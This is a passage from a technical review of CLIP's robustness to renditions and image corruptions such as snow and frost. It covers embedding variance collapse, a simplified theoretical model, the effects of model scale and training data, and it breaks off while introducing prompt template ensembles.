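It is less clear whether CLIP needs to see each object in each style. It might learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests this by controlling which classes appear in which styles in the training data. Training on a wider variety of styles improved accuracy both on an entirely new style and on new classes in a partly familiar style. Accuracy was sometimes lower in the second case, even though the model had already seen other classes in that style. This may be because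 the model learns to associate a style with the classes it has seen in it, and so mistakes a sketch of a dog for another animal it has seen in sketches.

### Is it cheating to train on cartoons?

According to the 2024 paper, web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to unseen styles. That is a fair criticism of using an ImageNet-R score as evidence that CLIP can handle styles it wasn't trained on, but a much weaker criticism of CLIP as a classifier. Someone who wants to sort cartoons needs correct labels, and a model trained on millions of other cartoons is better at producing them. People who are tested on drawings have also seen many drawings before.

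Nguyen and colleagues note that it is unclear what should count as familiar data for a model trained on the general web, so they use effective robustness, which makes no assumption about whether the training data resembled either test set. By that measure, CLIP is robust on ImageNet-R. But the result depends on the choice of standard test. Crabbé and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues that used YFCC-15M as a second standard test alongside ImageNet. Measured that way, none of the models in the study, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

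Captions also help, even if they don't make a model more robust when the images are the same. A supervised classifier can learn from cartoons too, but only after someone labels them. The researcher in the 2024 study sorted 750 to 1,000 pictures an hour into three styles. At that speed, sorting LAION-Rendition's 16 million pictures would take at least 16,000 hours, and choosing among 1,000 object classes would be slower. Captions already exist for pictures of all kinds, so a model can train on a wide range of styles with little labelling effort.

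A high ImageNet-R score is a poor guide to how CLIP will do on pictures unlike those on the web. Wang and colleagues suspect that computer-altered images are also missing from CLIP's training data, which would fit its lack of a clear advantage on ImageNet-C.

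## What do snow and frost do to CLIP's image embeddings?

Snow lowers zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by changing the image embedding, the vector that CLIP compares with each class's text embedding. Several teams have measured this change since 2025. As a corruption gets stronger, the embeddings of different pictures become more alike, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. Corrupted pictures also come to share something that favours a few classes.

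In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) used CLIP's ViT-B/16 to embed a clean and a corrupted version of each ImageNet validation photograph. They used ten corruptions, only four of them from ImageNet-C. At the highest severity, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 depending on the corruption.

They describe the embedding's direction as largely preserved, which seems overstated. A similarity of 0.72 is an angle of about 44 degrees, and CLIP gives even unrelated pictures quite similar embeddings. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.79 between different clean pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in 10 classes. Those pictures are probably more alike than ImageNet's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a photograph's embedding has changed a lot if it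 is only 0.72 similar to that of the clean version, since a few hundredths can decide which class CLIP picks.

### Variance within and between classes

How far one embedding moves matters less than how it ends up relative to the others. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured this with two kinds of variance. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $\bar{z}_c$ for the average embedding of the $N_c$ images in class $c$, and $\bar{z}$ for the average over all images:

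$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert \bar{z}_c - \bar{z} \rVert^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert z_i - \bar{z}_c \rVert^2$$

Between-class variance measures how far apart the average embeddings of different classes are, such as goldfinch and lighthouse, while within-class variance measures how much the embeddings in one class differ among themselves. The two add up to the total variance, and classification is easiest when most of the total lies between classes.

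Bao and colleagues found that the variance of CLIP's image embeddings, both within and between classes, falls as severity rises for all 15 corruptions. They call this variance collapse. Embeddings of snowy goldfinches become more like each other, which would be harmless in itself, but they also become more like those of snowy lighthouses, which makes the two classes harder to tell apart.

Kang and Guo's similarities measure the same thing. Because every embedding has length 1, the total variance equals 1 minus the average similarity between two pictures, as long as the classes are equally common. For CLIP's ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the conversion gives:

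| Pictures | Average similarity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Weather and most blurs | 0.82–0.85 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Most digital corruptions | 0.86–0.87 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Noise | 0.90–0.92 | 0.08–0.10 |

Snow and frost therefore compress the embeddings much less than noise does, and they also reduce accuracy less here. Maharana and colleagues measured 90.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 with this encoder, and Huang and colleagues measured 73.8% under snow, 77.3% under frost and 37.9% under Gaussian noise. Across the 15 corruptions, the correlation between compression and the accuracy drop is 0.91. Kang and Guo saw compression in all seven CLIP-style models they tested, which differ in training data, training method and encoder type, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's original models.

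### How closely accuracy follows the variance

Bao and colleagues also compared each kind of variance with accuracy. For CIFAR-100-C, a similar test with 100 classes, they used 76 settings: the clean images, plus 15 corruptions at five severities each. The correlations with accuracy were:

| Test | CLIP's image encoder | Between-class | Within-class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/32 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
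| CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-L/14 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.98 is very high, but the within-class column is a reason for caution. Lower within-class variance should make classification easier, yet here it coincides with lower accuracy. Stronger corruption probably lowers both, and any quantity that falls with severity will correlate with accuracy. The table does show that between-class variance tracks accuracy more closely than the other two quantities on all three tests.

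There is some evidence that greater between-class variance causes higher accuracy, since Bao and colleagues' adaptation method increases both. But the method also adjusts the text embeddings, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

### A simplified model of the collapse

To explain why both variances fall, Bao and colleagues analyse a simplified encoder that sorts images into two equally common classes. Before scaling, the vector for each image has four separate parts:

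- **Class signal:** $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other.
- **Irrelevant content**, such as the background: $d_{\text{irr}}$ numbers, each randomly +1 or −1.
- **Shared corruption signal:** $s\delta$, the same for every image, where $s$ is the severity.
- **Random noise from the corruption:** $d_{\text{noise}}$ numbers, each randomly $+s$ or $-s$.

The encoder then scales the vector to length 1, as CLIP does. The squared length before scaling is the sum of the squares of the four parts:

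$$Z^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}$$

Averaged over many images of one class, the irrelevant content and the random noise cancel out, which leaves $(\pm\mu, s\delta)/Z$ in the class-signal and shared-corruption parts. Averaged over both classes, the class signal cancels as well and only $s\delta/Z$ remains. The distance from a class average to the overall average is therefore $\lVert\mu\rVert/Z$, and squaring it gives the theorem's first formula:

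$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}$$

Within a class, images differ only in their irrelevant content and random noise, so the within-class variance is

$$V_{\text{within}} = \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}$$

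Take some invented numbers: $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 4$, $d_{\text{irr}} = 6$, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 9$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 1$. (The severity $s$ here is a multiplier, unrelated to ImageNet-C's levels 1 to 5.)

| Severity $s$ | $Z^2$ | Between-class variance | Within-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 4 + 6 + 9 + 1 = 20 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
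| 3 | 4 + 6 + 81 + 9 = 100 | 4/100 = 0.04 | 15/100 = 0.15 |

Before the embedding is scaled to a fixed length, the class signal is as strong at severity 3 as on clean images. Scaling shrinks the signal because the corruption accounts for most of the embedding's length.

Between-class variance falls with severity whenever the corruption adds anything. Within-class variance falls only if the shared signal is strong enough relative to the random noise, that is, if $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 > \lVert\mu\rVert^2 \, d_{\text{noise}} / d_{\text{irr}}$. With no shared signal, random noise would spread images of the same class further apart. Since Bao and colleagues measured a fall in within-class variance for every corruption, they infer that real corruptions add a large shared component to CLIP's embeddings. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on the mathematical model being roughly right.

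### What the theorem doesn't show

The proof applies to the simplified encoder in the limit of infinitely many images. It assumes that the four parts never mix, that the shared signal is identical in every image, and that the final scaling layer is simpler than CLIP's. Nobody has shown that a trained CLIP encoder separates its embeddings like this.

In the model, the embeddings of clean images share no component, so their average similarity is 0, but Kang and Guo report an average of 0.79 for real clean images. Real embeddings therefore share a large component even without corruption, and corruption enlarges it.

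The model also represents corruption as an addition to the class signal that never damages it. But snow and frost do damage the signal by hiding parts of the object, so the real loss of class signal could be worse than the formula implies.

The theorem doesn't prove that accuracy falls, either. Scaling divides all of an image's class scores by the same number, so it can't change which class ranks first. If the text embeddings responded only to the class signal, the simplified classifier would stay 100% accurate at any severity, even as between-class variance approached zero.

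Errors appear when the text embeddings also respond to the corruption. In the invented example, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 2 and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is 3. Suppose the two classes are goldfinch and lighthouse, and the shared signal also counts towards goldfinch with a weight of 0.3. Leaving out the random parts, goldfinch's lead before scaling is $\pm 2 + 0.9s$, with a plus for goldfinch pictures and a minus for lighthouse pictures. At severity 1, the lead is 2.9 for goldfinches and −1.1 for lighthouses, so both get the right label. At severity 3, the leads are 4.7 and 0.7, so the classifier labels every picture a goldfinch and accuracy drops to 50%.

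A second simplified model, by Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, does link severity to accuracy. It reduces the embedding to a single number, the sum of a class part with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent corruption part with a standard deviation of $s$. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the sign of the sum decides between two classes. The accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

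which gives 75% at $s = 1$ and 60% at $s = 3$. In this model, the corruption pushes as many images towards one class as towards the other. It therefore explains random errors, but not why CLIP's mistakes pile up on particular classes.

### Do corrupted pictures favour certain classes?

Deng and colleagues compared how often CLIP predicts each CIFAR-10 class with how often the class occurs. All 15 corruptions widened the mismatch. To test whether a shared signal caused this, they cut a batch of corrupted images into patches and shuffled the patches into jumbled images, which keep the corruption but show no recognisable object. They then subtracted a multiple of the jumbled images' average embedding from each unshuffled image's embedding.

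This raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 24.5% to 26.2%, with the text embeddings unchanged. The shared component therefore causes some of the errors, but removing it this way recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. Some of the gain may not come from removing corruption, because the embeddings of the jumbled pictures also contain whatever CLIP's embeddings of clean images have in common.

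Kang and Guo prove that when image embeddings are compressed enough, every image is assigned to the same class. If all image embeddings lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction, and one class's similarity to that direction exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2\varepsilon$, then no embedding is far enough from that direction for another class to have the highest similarity.

Real corruptions are far from this limit. The strongest compression reported for this encoder is an average similarity of 0.92, which puts a typical embedding about 0.29 from the average direction. For the proof to guarantee that such an embedding is assigned to the leading class, that class would have to lead by at least 0.57, but CLIP's top classes are often only a few hundredths apart. Compression pushes predictions in the direction the proof shows, but the actual bias under snow or frost is only partial.

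### Near misses under frost

Huang and colleagues looked at the class scores themselves, mainly under frost at severity 5. For each mislabelled picture, they measured how far the right class $y$ was behind the wrong winner $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta = s_{\hat{y}} - s_y$$

In a substantial fraction of the errors, the similarity gap between the winning class and the right one was no more than 0.03. CLIP can still be confident in these errors, because even a gap of 0.03 makes the wrong class about 20 times as probable as the right one. The right class also didn't necessarily come second, since many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can lie within 0.03 of the winner.

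They also measured a local margin. The candidates are all classes scoring within 0.03 of the top class, and the margin is the lowest candidate score minus the highest score among the remaining classes. If four classes score 0.28, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20, the first two are candidates and the margin is 0.26 − 0.22 = 0.04. This margin shrinks as corruption gets more severe.

The shrinking margin shows that the candidate classes no longer score clearly higher than the rest. Huang and colleagues say a vanishing margin means that outside classes begin to outscore the candidates, but their definition rules that out, because any class that scored as high as a candidate would be a candidate itself.

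CLIP's predictions were also much more concentrated on a few classes under frost than on clean pictures, and more concentrated than the true mix of classes. This is consistent with the small margins, because when the part of the embedding that depends on the object gets weaker, a slight advantage that frost gives to one class can decide the label of many different pictures.

### What fixed text embeddings can and can't recover

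Frost on a picture doesn't change the text embeddings, so whether they can still give the right label depends on what information remains in the image embedding. If frost made photographs of two terrier breeds produce exactly the same embedding, each class would get the same score for both photographs, and no text embeddings, fixed or rewritten, could label both correctly. Maharana and colleagues make the related point that methods that adapt only the text leave the corrupted image's features unchanged.

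Detail missing from the embedding may still be in the picture. A modified image encoder could recover it, unless the snow or frost has hidden it completely.

When CLIP narrowly picks the wrong class, the image embedding still contains useful evidence about the right one. In an invented example, a frosted picture of a goldfinch scores 0.24 for "goldfinch" and 0.26 for "shower curtain". If frosted pictures in general score 0.03 too high for "shower curtain", subtracting that excess leaves 0.23, and "goldfinch" wins without any change to its text embedding.

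Huang and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, which gradually lowers the scores of classes that CLIP predicts too often. With both encoders unchanged, it raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 24.5% to 28.1%. The embeddings of at least 28.1% of the pictures must therefore have held enough class information for a correct label. The correction can't separate the two terriers with identical embeddings, because it changes both photographs' scores by the same amount.

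## Do larger models lose less?

Among CLIP models with the same kind of training, larger ones usually lose less accuracy on both renditions and corruptions. On corruptions, most of the improvement is expected because the larger models are more accurate in general. Size is a poor guide to these losses when the models come from different teams.

"Larger" can mean four things. A model can have more parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It can cut each image into more patches. It can train on more data, either more pictures or more passes over the same ones. Or it can take in images with more pixels. For a vision transformer, the number of patches depends on the side of the image and the side of a patch, both in pixels:

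$$\text{patches} = \left(\frac{\text{image side}}{\text{patch side}}\right)^2$$

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, list the size and cost of the common designs (the patch counts follow from the formula):

| Image encoder | Image side | Parameters | Patches | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 pixels | 88 million | 49 | 4 billion |
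| ViT-B/16 | 224 pixels | 87 million | 196 | 18 billion |
| ViT-B/16 | 384 pixels | 87 million | 576 | 56 billion |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 pixels | 304 million | 256 | 81 billion |
| ViT-L/14 | 336 pixels | 305 million | 576 | 191 billion |
| ViT-H/14 | 224 pixels | 632 million | 256 | 167 billion |

ViT-B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32, but it does four times the computation because it processes four times as many image patches.

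### CLIP's larger ResNets

Wang and colleagues also tested two larger CLIP ResNets that have no supervised counterpart. Their names, ResNet-50x4 and ResNet-50x16, refer to roughly 4 and 16 times the computation of a ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C scores are averages over all five severities:

| CLIP image encoder | Clean | ImageNet-R | Snow | Frost | Mean of 15 corruptions | Retained on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
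| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 60.5% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 68.0% | 28.3% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 66.3% | 72.6% | 30.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.7% | 79.2% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 34.3% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 63.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 43.5% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 64.1% |

The largest ResNet is 15 points more accurate than the smallest on images with added snow and 11 points more accurate on clean photographs, but it still mislabels 62% of the snow images.

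OpenAI made the x4 and x16 networks deeper and wider and also gave them larger images, 288 and 384 pixels a side instead of 224, so this series can't separate the effect of network size from that of image size. Since the released ImageNet-C images are only 224 pixels a side, the larger input size should, if anything, make the largest ResNet's accuracy loss look worse than it is.

The type of encoder matters at least as much as size here. ResNet-50x16 is 7 points more accurate than ViT-B/32 on clean photographs, but only 1 point more accurate on corrupted ones.

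ViT-B/16 differs from ViT-B/32 mainly in its smaller patches. The share of accuracy retained across all corruptions hardly changes between the two, but it rises from 54% to 64% under snow and from 59% to 62% under frost. It falls from 65% to 60% under elastic distortion, and slightly under noise. The gain under snow fits the idea that smaller patches make flakes easier to separate from the object, but the comparison involves only two networks.

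Larger ResNets' predictions also change less often as snow moves across a picture. The flip rate, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, is 118 for CLIP's ResNet-50, 102 for ResNet-50x4 and 89 for ResNet-50x16. ViT-B/32 has a lower rate than all three, at 71.

Larger models don't do better on every kind of altered image. On the repainted photographs of Stylized ImageNet, accuracy rises from 12.7% for CLIP's ResNet-50 to 21.3% for ResNet-50x4, then falls to 20.5% for ResNet-50x16. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class on each photograph, CLIP's ResNet-50 chose that class 40% of the time and ResNet-50x16 chose it 50% of the time, possibly because the larger model is better at reading.

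### More parameters, same data and resolution

The best evidence on parameters comes from two of OpenAI's vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. OpenAI trained both on the same 400 million pairs, and both take 224-pixel images. ViT-L/14 has three and a half times the parameters and about 30% more patches. Huang and colleagues tested both zero-shot at severity 5 with the same prompt:

| Corruption, severity 5 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Gain |
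|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 32.4% | 49.9% | 17.5 points |
| Frost | 29.8% | 44.1% | 14.3 points |
| Fog | 35.8% | 49.7% | 13.9 points |
| Brightness | 54.0% | 65.4% | 11.4 points |
| Gaussian noise | 11.2% | 27.4% | 16.2 points |
| Pixelation | 31.0% | 53.5% | 22.5 points |
| JPEG compression | 33.3% | 42.2% | 8.9 points |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 24.5% | 39.6% | 15.0 points |

These are large gains. ViT-L/14 labels more pictures correctly in the heaviest snow than ViT-B/16 does on average over all five levels of snow.

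On clean photographs, Cherti and colleagues measured 68.3% accuracy for ViT-B/16 and 75.5% for ViT-L/14, a gain of only about 7 points. They may have used different prompts from Huang and colleagues, who used only one. If we combine the two sources, ViT-B/16 retains about 47% of its clean accuracy in the heaviest snow and ViT-L/14 about 66%. For frost, the figures are 44% and 58%.

The extra patches probably explain little of this. Going from 49 to 196 patches raised CLIP's average on ImageNet-C by less than 4 points, and here the increase is only from 196 to 256 patches.

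### Is it robustness, or just fewer mistakes?

A model that makes proportionally fewer mistakes on all images will also have a smaller accuracy drop. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30% of clean photographs and 60% of snowy ones, a drop of 30 points. If a larger version makes a quarter fewer mistakes on both, its error rates are 22.5% and 45%, and the drop shrinks to 22.5 points. The share of clean accuracy it keeps on snowy photographs rises from 57% to 71%. The larger model loses less by both measures without being specially suited to snow.

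Cherti and colleagues describe how errors fall with a power law, where $E$ is the error rate and $C$ is the total computation spent on training:

$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, and ten times the computation multiplies the error rate by $10^{\alpha}$. (The constant $\beta$ has nothing to do with the baseline curve used for effective robustness.) If clean and shifted errors have the same exponent, the drop follows the same law:

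$$\text{drop} = E_{\text{shift}} - E_{\text{clean}} = (\beta_{\text{shift}} - \beta_{\text{clean}})\, C^{\alpha}$$

Cherti and colleagues fitted exponents for ImageNet and for a group of shifted tests that includes ImageNet-R but not ImageNet-C. The fits used only the best model in each range of training computation.

| Training data | Exponent, ImageNet | Exponent, shifted tests | Fewer errors per tenfold computation |
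|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 22% on ImageNet, 26% on shifted tests |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −0.16 | −0.24 | 31% on ImageNet, 42% on shifted tests |

For the LAION models, the two exponents are nearly the same, and Cherti and colleagues conclude that robustness improves along with ordinary accuracy. OpenAI's models improve faster on the shifted tests, but that fit is based on only three models.

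The same check works for individual pairs of models. The table gives the share of errors that disappears when the smaller model is replaced with the larger one:

| From smaller to larger | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, mean | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 to ResNet-50x16, severities 1–5 | 27% | 47% | 20% | 20% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, severities 1–5 | 14% | 28% | 6% | 14% |
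| CLIP ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, severity 5 | 23% | – | 20% | 26% |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | 34% | 55% | – | – |

As CLIP models get larger, their errors on ImageNet-C fall no faster than their errors on clean photographs, and in the first two rows they fall more slowly. The larger models lose less on ImageNet-C because they are more accurate in general. In one row, errors on snow fall slightly faster than errors on clean photographs, but that row combines two sources, so the difference is weak evidence.

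As models get larger, errors on renditions fall almost twice as fast as errors on clean photographs. This may be partly because some ImageNet photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels, which cause errors that a larger model can't fix and make progress on clean photographs look slower than it is. These labels don't explain why corruptions behave differently from renditions, because the corrupted copies have the same labels as the originals.

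### Size and training data have to grow together

Cherti and colleagues trained CLIP models on three amounts of LAION data, changing one factor at a time. These are zero-shot accuracies averaged over the same five shifted tests that Crabbé and colleagues used. Every model saw 34 billion samples, counting repeats:

| Image encoder | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
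| ViT-B/32 | 43.0% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.3% | 57.1% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.2% | 65.3% | 67.6% |

Training on 80 million pairs repeated each picture more than 400 times. ViT-L/14 trained on those pairs is less accurate than ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million, even though it has three and a half times the parameters. Going from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs adds only about 2 points.

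More data also requires longer training to improve accuracy. When ViT-B/32 was trained on only 13 billion samples, the larger dataset made almost no difference (49.0% with 400 million pairs and 48.8% with 2.3 billion). The benefit appeared at 34 billion samples.

On ImageNet-R, the models trained on 2.3 billion pairs scored 76.5% with ViT-B/32, 80.6% with ViT-B/16, 87.4% with ViT-L/14 and 89.3% with ViT-H/14. The larger ViT-g/14 scored lower than ViT-H/14, at 88.7%, probably because it was trained for 13 billion samples instead of 34 billion.

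Memorised test pictures explain almost none of ViT-H/14's accuracy on ImageNet-R renditions. Some of the pictures are also on the web, so a large model could have memorised them. Cherti and colleagues looked for duplicates with an image-matching program, which flagged 3.8% of ImageNet-R. Removing those pictures from the test lowered the model's accuracy from 89.32% to 89.21%.

The power law also predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 80.5% for a ViT-G/14 trained on 34 billion samples. Sun and colleagues later listed a model of that design, OpenCLIP-G/14, at 80.4% after 39 billion samples. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 92.8%.

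Larger models may also keep more of their robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 lost 11.8 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 5.7 for ViT-L/14 and 6.0 for ViT-H/14. But Cherti and colleagues used a learning rate about five times higher for ViT-B/16 than for the other two. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate alone changed accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points, so the larger models' lower learning rates could account for much of the difference.

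### EVA-CLIP and the ceiling on ImageNet-R

The EVA-CLIP series goes far beyond these sizes, up to 18 billion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | Samples seen | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14 | 1.1 billion | 11 billion | 78.5% | 92.5% |
| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+ | 1.3 billion | 11 billion | 79.3% | 92.7% |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 5.0 billion | 9 billion | 82.1% | 94.7% |
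| EVA-CLIP-8B | 8.1 billion | 9 billion | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 18.1 billion | 6 billion | 83.8% | 95.7% |

Accuracy on renditions rises with each increase in model size, but slowly. A model with 16 times the parameters is 3.2 points more accurate. The improvement is larger in relative terms, since the error rate falls by 43%, from 7.5% to 4.3%.

Sun and colleagues say that they kept the training data constant at about 2 billion pairs, but the smallest model used LAION-400M. The larger models also saw fewer samples, which should have put them at a disadvantage. However, before training each large model on captions, the team gave it an advantage by training its image encoder to reproduce the features of a smaller EVA-CLIP model. The table therefore shows the combined effect of model size and these differences in training.

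The last step, from 8 to 18 billion parameters, raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.4 points, or about 120 of the 30,000 pictures. The margin of error on a single score this high is about 0.2 points, so the difference between the two models is barely distinguishable from chance variation.

Much smaller models reach the same level. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compare zero-shot classifiers whose image encoders are all ViT-L, with about 300 million parameters:

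| Zero-shot classifier with a ViT-L encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) | 76.6% | 89.0% |
| dino.txt, built on DINOv2 | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| dino.txt, built on DINOv3 | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 80.4% | 93.2% |
| Perception Encoder | 83.5% | 95.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1% | 95.7% |

SigLIP 2 matches EVA-CLIP-18B's accuracy on renditions with an image encoder nearly 60 times smaller. These six models are all the same size, yet their accuracy varies by 7 points, more than twice what the EVA-CLIP series gained from larger models. Better data and training methods have therefore raised rendition accuracy more than the last tenfold increase in size.

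Several of the best models, including InternVL-C and Google's BASIC-L, score between 95.7% and 95.8% on ImageNet-R. Such close scores from such different models suggest that accuracy can't go far above 96%, perhaps because some labels are wrong or some pictures are too ambiguous. Until someone checks the remaining errors for these problems, a small lead at this level is weak evidence that one model is better than another at recognising cartoons.

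### Larger images

Image resolution usually has a small effect on accuracy on renditions when a model has trained at that resolution. Sun and colleagues report that DFN5B-CLIP-H/14, a CLIP model trained on 5 billion filtered image-text pairs, scored 92.9% on ImageNet-R with images 224 pixels a side. A version with some extra training at 378 pixels scored 93.6%. Cherti and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16 gained 1.2 points from 384-pixel images, at three times the computation. Among the models they first fine-tuned on 12,000 ImageNet classes, larger images raised ViT-B/32's score by 3.3 points but lowered those of ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 by about half a point.

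A model that isn't prepared for larger images can do much worse with them. Siméoni and colleagues tested ConvNeXts at 256 and 512 pixels. On ImageNet-R, the large supervised version fell from 58.4% to 46.6% at the higher resolution, while a ConvNeXt of the same size that they had trained to imitate DINOv3 rose from 81.3% to 82.4%. The supervised model lost only 1.5 points on ordinary photographs. A comparison at one fixed resolution can make a supervised model look far less robust than it is at the size it was built for.

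### Nine large encoders on both tests

Nearly all of the large models above have scores on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNet-C. In August 2025, Siméoni and colleagues tested nine large encoders on both by training a linear probe for each on ImageNet. Their ImageNet-C figure is an error score, presumably the mCE, so lower is better. Here are the encoders in approximate order of size:

| Image encoder | Parameters | Learned from | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error score |
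|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | about 1 billion | images only | 81.1% | 24.1 |
| Franca | about 1 billion | images only | 67.6% | 40.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | about 1 billion | images and text | 92.2% | 30.0 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | about 1 billion | other encoders | 83.8% | 27.1 |
| Perception Encoder | about 2 billion | images and text | 92.2% | 22.7 |
| AIMv2 | 3 billion | images and text | 82.3% | 29.5 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | images only | 91.1% | 19.6 |
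| Web-DINO | 7 billion | images only | 75.6% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 18 billion | images and text | 85.2% | 33.0 |

Larger encoders don't consistently score better on either test. The largest has the second-worst score on ImageNet-C. The four with about 1 billion parameters range from 24.1 to 40.0 on that test, and the two with 7 billion differ by more than 11 points.

AlexNet mislabels about 86% of snowy images. If the scores are mCE values, which measure error relative to AlexNet's, and snow is a typical corruption, then DINOv3's probe, at 19.6, mislabels roughly 17% of snowy images, and EVA-CLIP-18B's, at 33.0, roughly 29%. Both error rates would be far lower than those of the zero-shot CLIP models of 2021, but these probes learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs and used images of 448 or 512 pixels.

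A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder tie on renditions, but SigLIP 2's error score on corruptions is 7 points higher than Perception Encoder's. DINOv2 does better than SigLIP 2 on corruptions but 11 points worse on renditions.

The DINO training method may explain part of this pattern. It teaches an encoder to give matching outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture, and some of the alterations, such as blurring and recolouring, resemble ImageNet-C corruptions. But Web-DINO and Franca use related methods and do much worse, so the method alone can't fully explain the pattern. DINOv3's team selected its training images carefully and included ImageNet's own training photographs, while Web-DINO's team scaled up without such selection.

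EVA-CLIP-18B's 85.2% on renditions also understates what it can do with a cartoon, since it scores 95.7% zero-shot.

Within one family, size still matters a great deal at the small end. The smaller DINOv3 models learned by imitating the 7-billion-parameter one, and Siméoni and colleagues tested them with the same kind of probe:

| DINOv3 model | Parameters | ImageNet photographs, corrected labels | ImageNet-R |
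|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 60.4% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 76.7% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 91.1% |

The smallest model is almost as good as the largest on photographs but 31 points worse on renditions. Most of that gap closes by 300 million parameters, and the next 22-fold increase adds only 3 points. Moving up from a very small model therefore helps a lot with cartoons or sculptures, but past a few hundred million parameters the choice of model family matters more than size. SigLIP 2's ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, scores 80.6% on the same test, about the same as the billion-parameter DINOv2.

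## Do better text prompts narrow the gap?

A larger CLIP model loses less accuracy, but it costs more to train and to run. Rewriting the text is almost free by comparison, because the user embeds the class names once and leaves the image encoder alone. Better wording can certainly raise accuracy. It narrows the gap only if it raises accuracy on renditions or snowy photographs by more than it raises clean accuracy. With $\Delta$ for the change that a new prompt makes,

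$$\Delta\,\text{drop} = \Delta A_{\text{clean}} - \Delta A_{\text{shift}}$$

and the gap has narrowed if this number is negative.

Measuring retained accuracy instead of the accuracy gap can change whether a prompt appears to help, just as it can change which of two models appears more robust. Neither measure can be calculated from accuracy on the shifted images alone, and several papers on prompts report little else.

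A user can fix the prompt's wording before testing or have a program tune it on each test image. Tuning it on test images is a form of test-time adaptation, so this section covers only prompts fixed in advance.

### Averaging many templates

A template ensemble fills several templates with the same class name and averages the results. With $T_1, \dots, T_K$ for the templates and $t_{c,k}$ for the text embedding of class $c$ in template $k$, scaled to length 1, the class vector is

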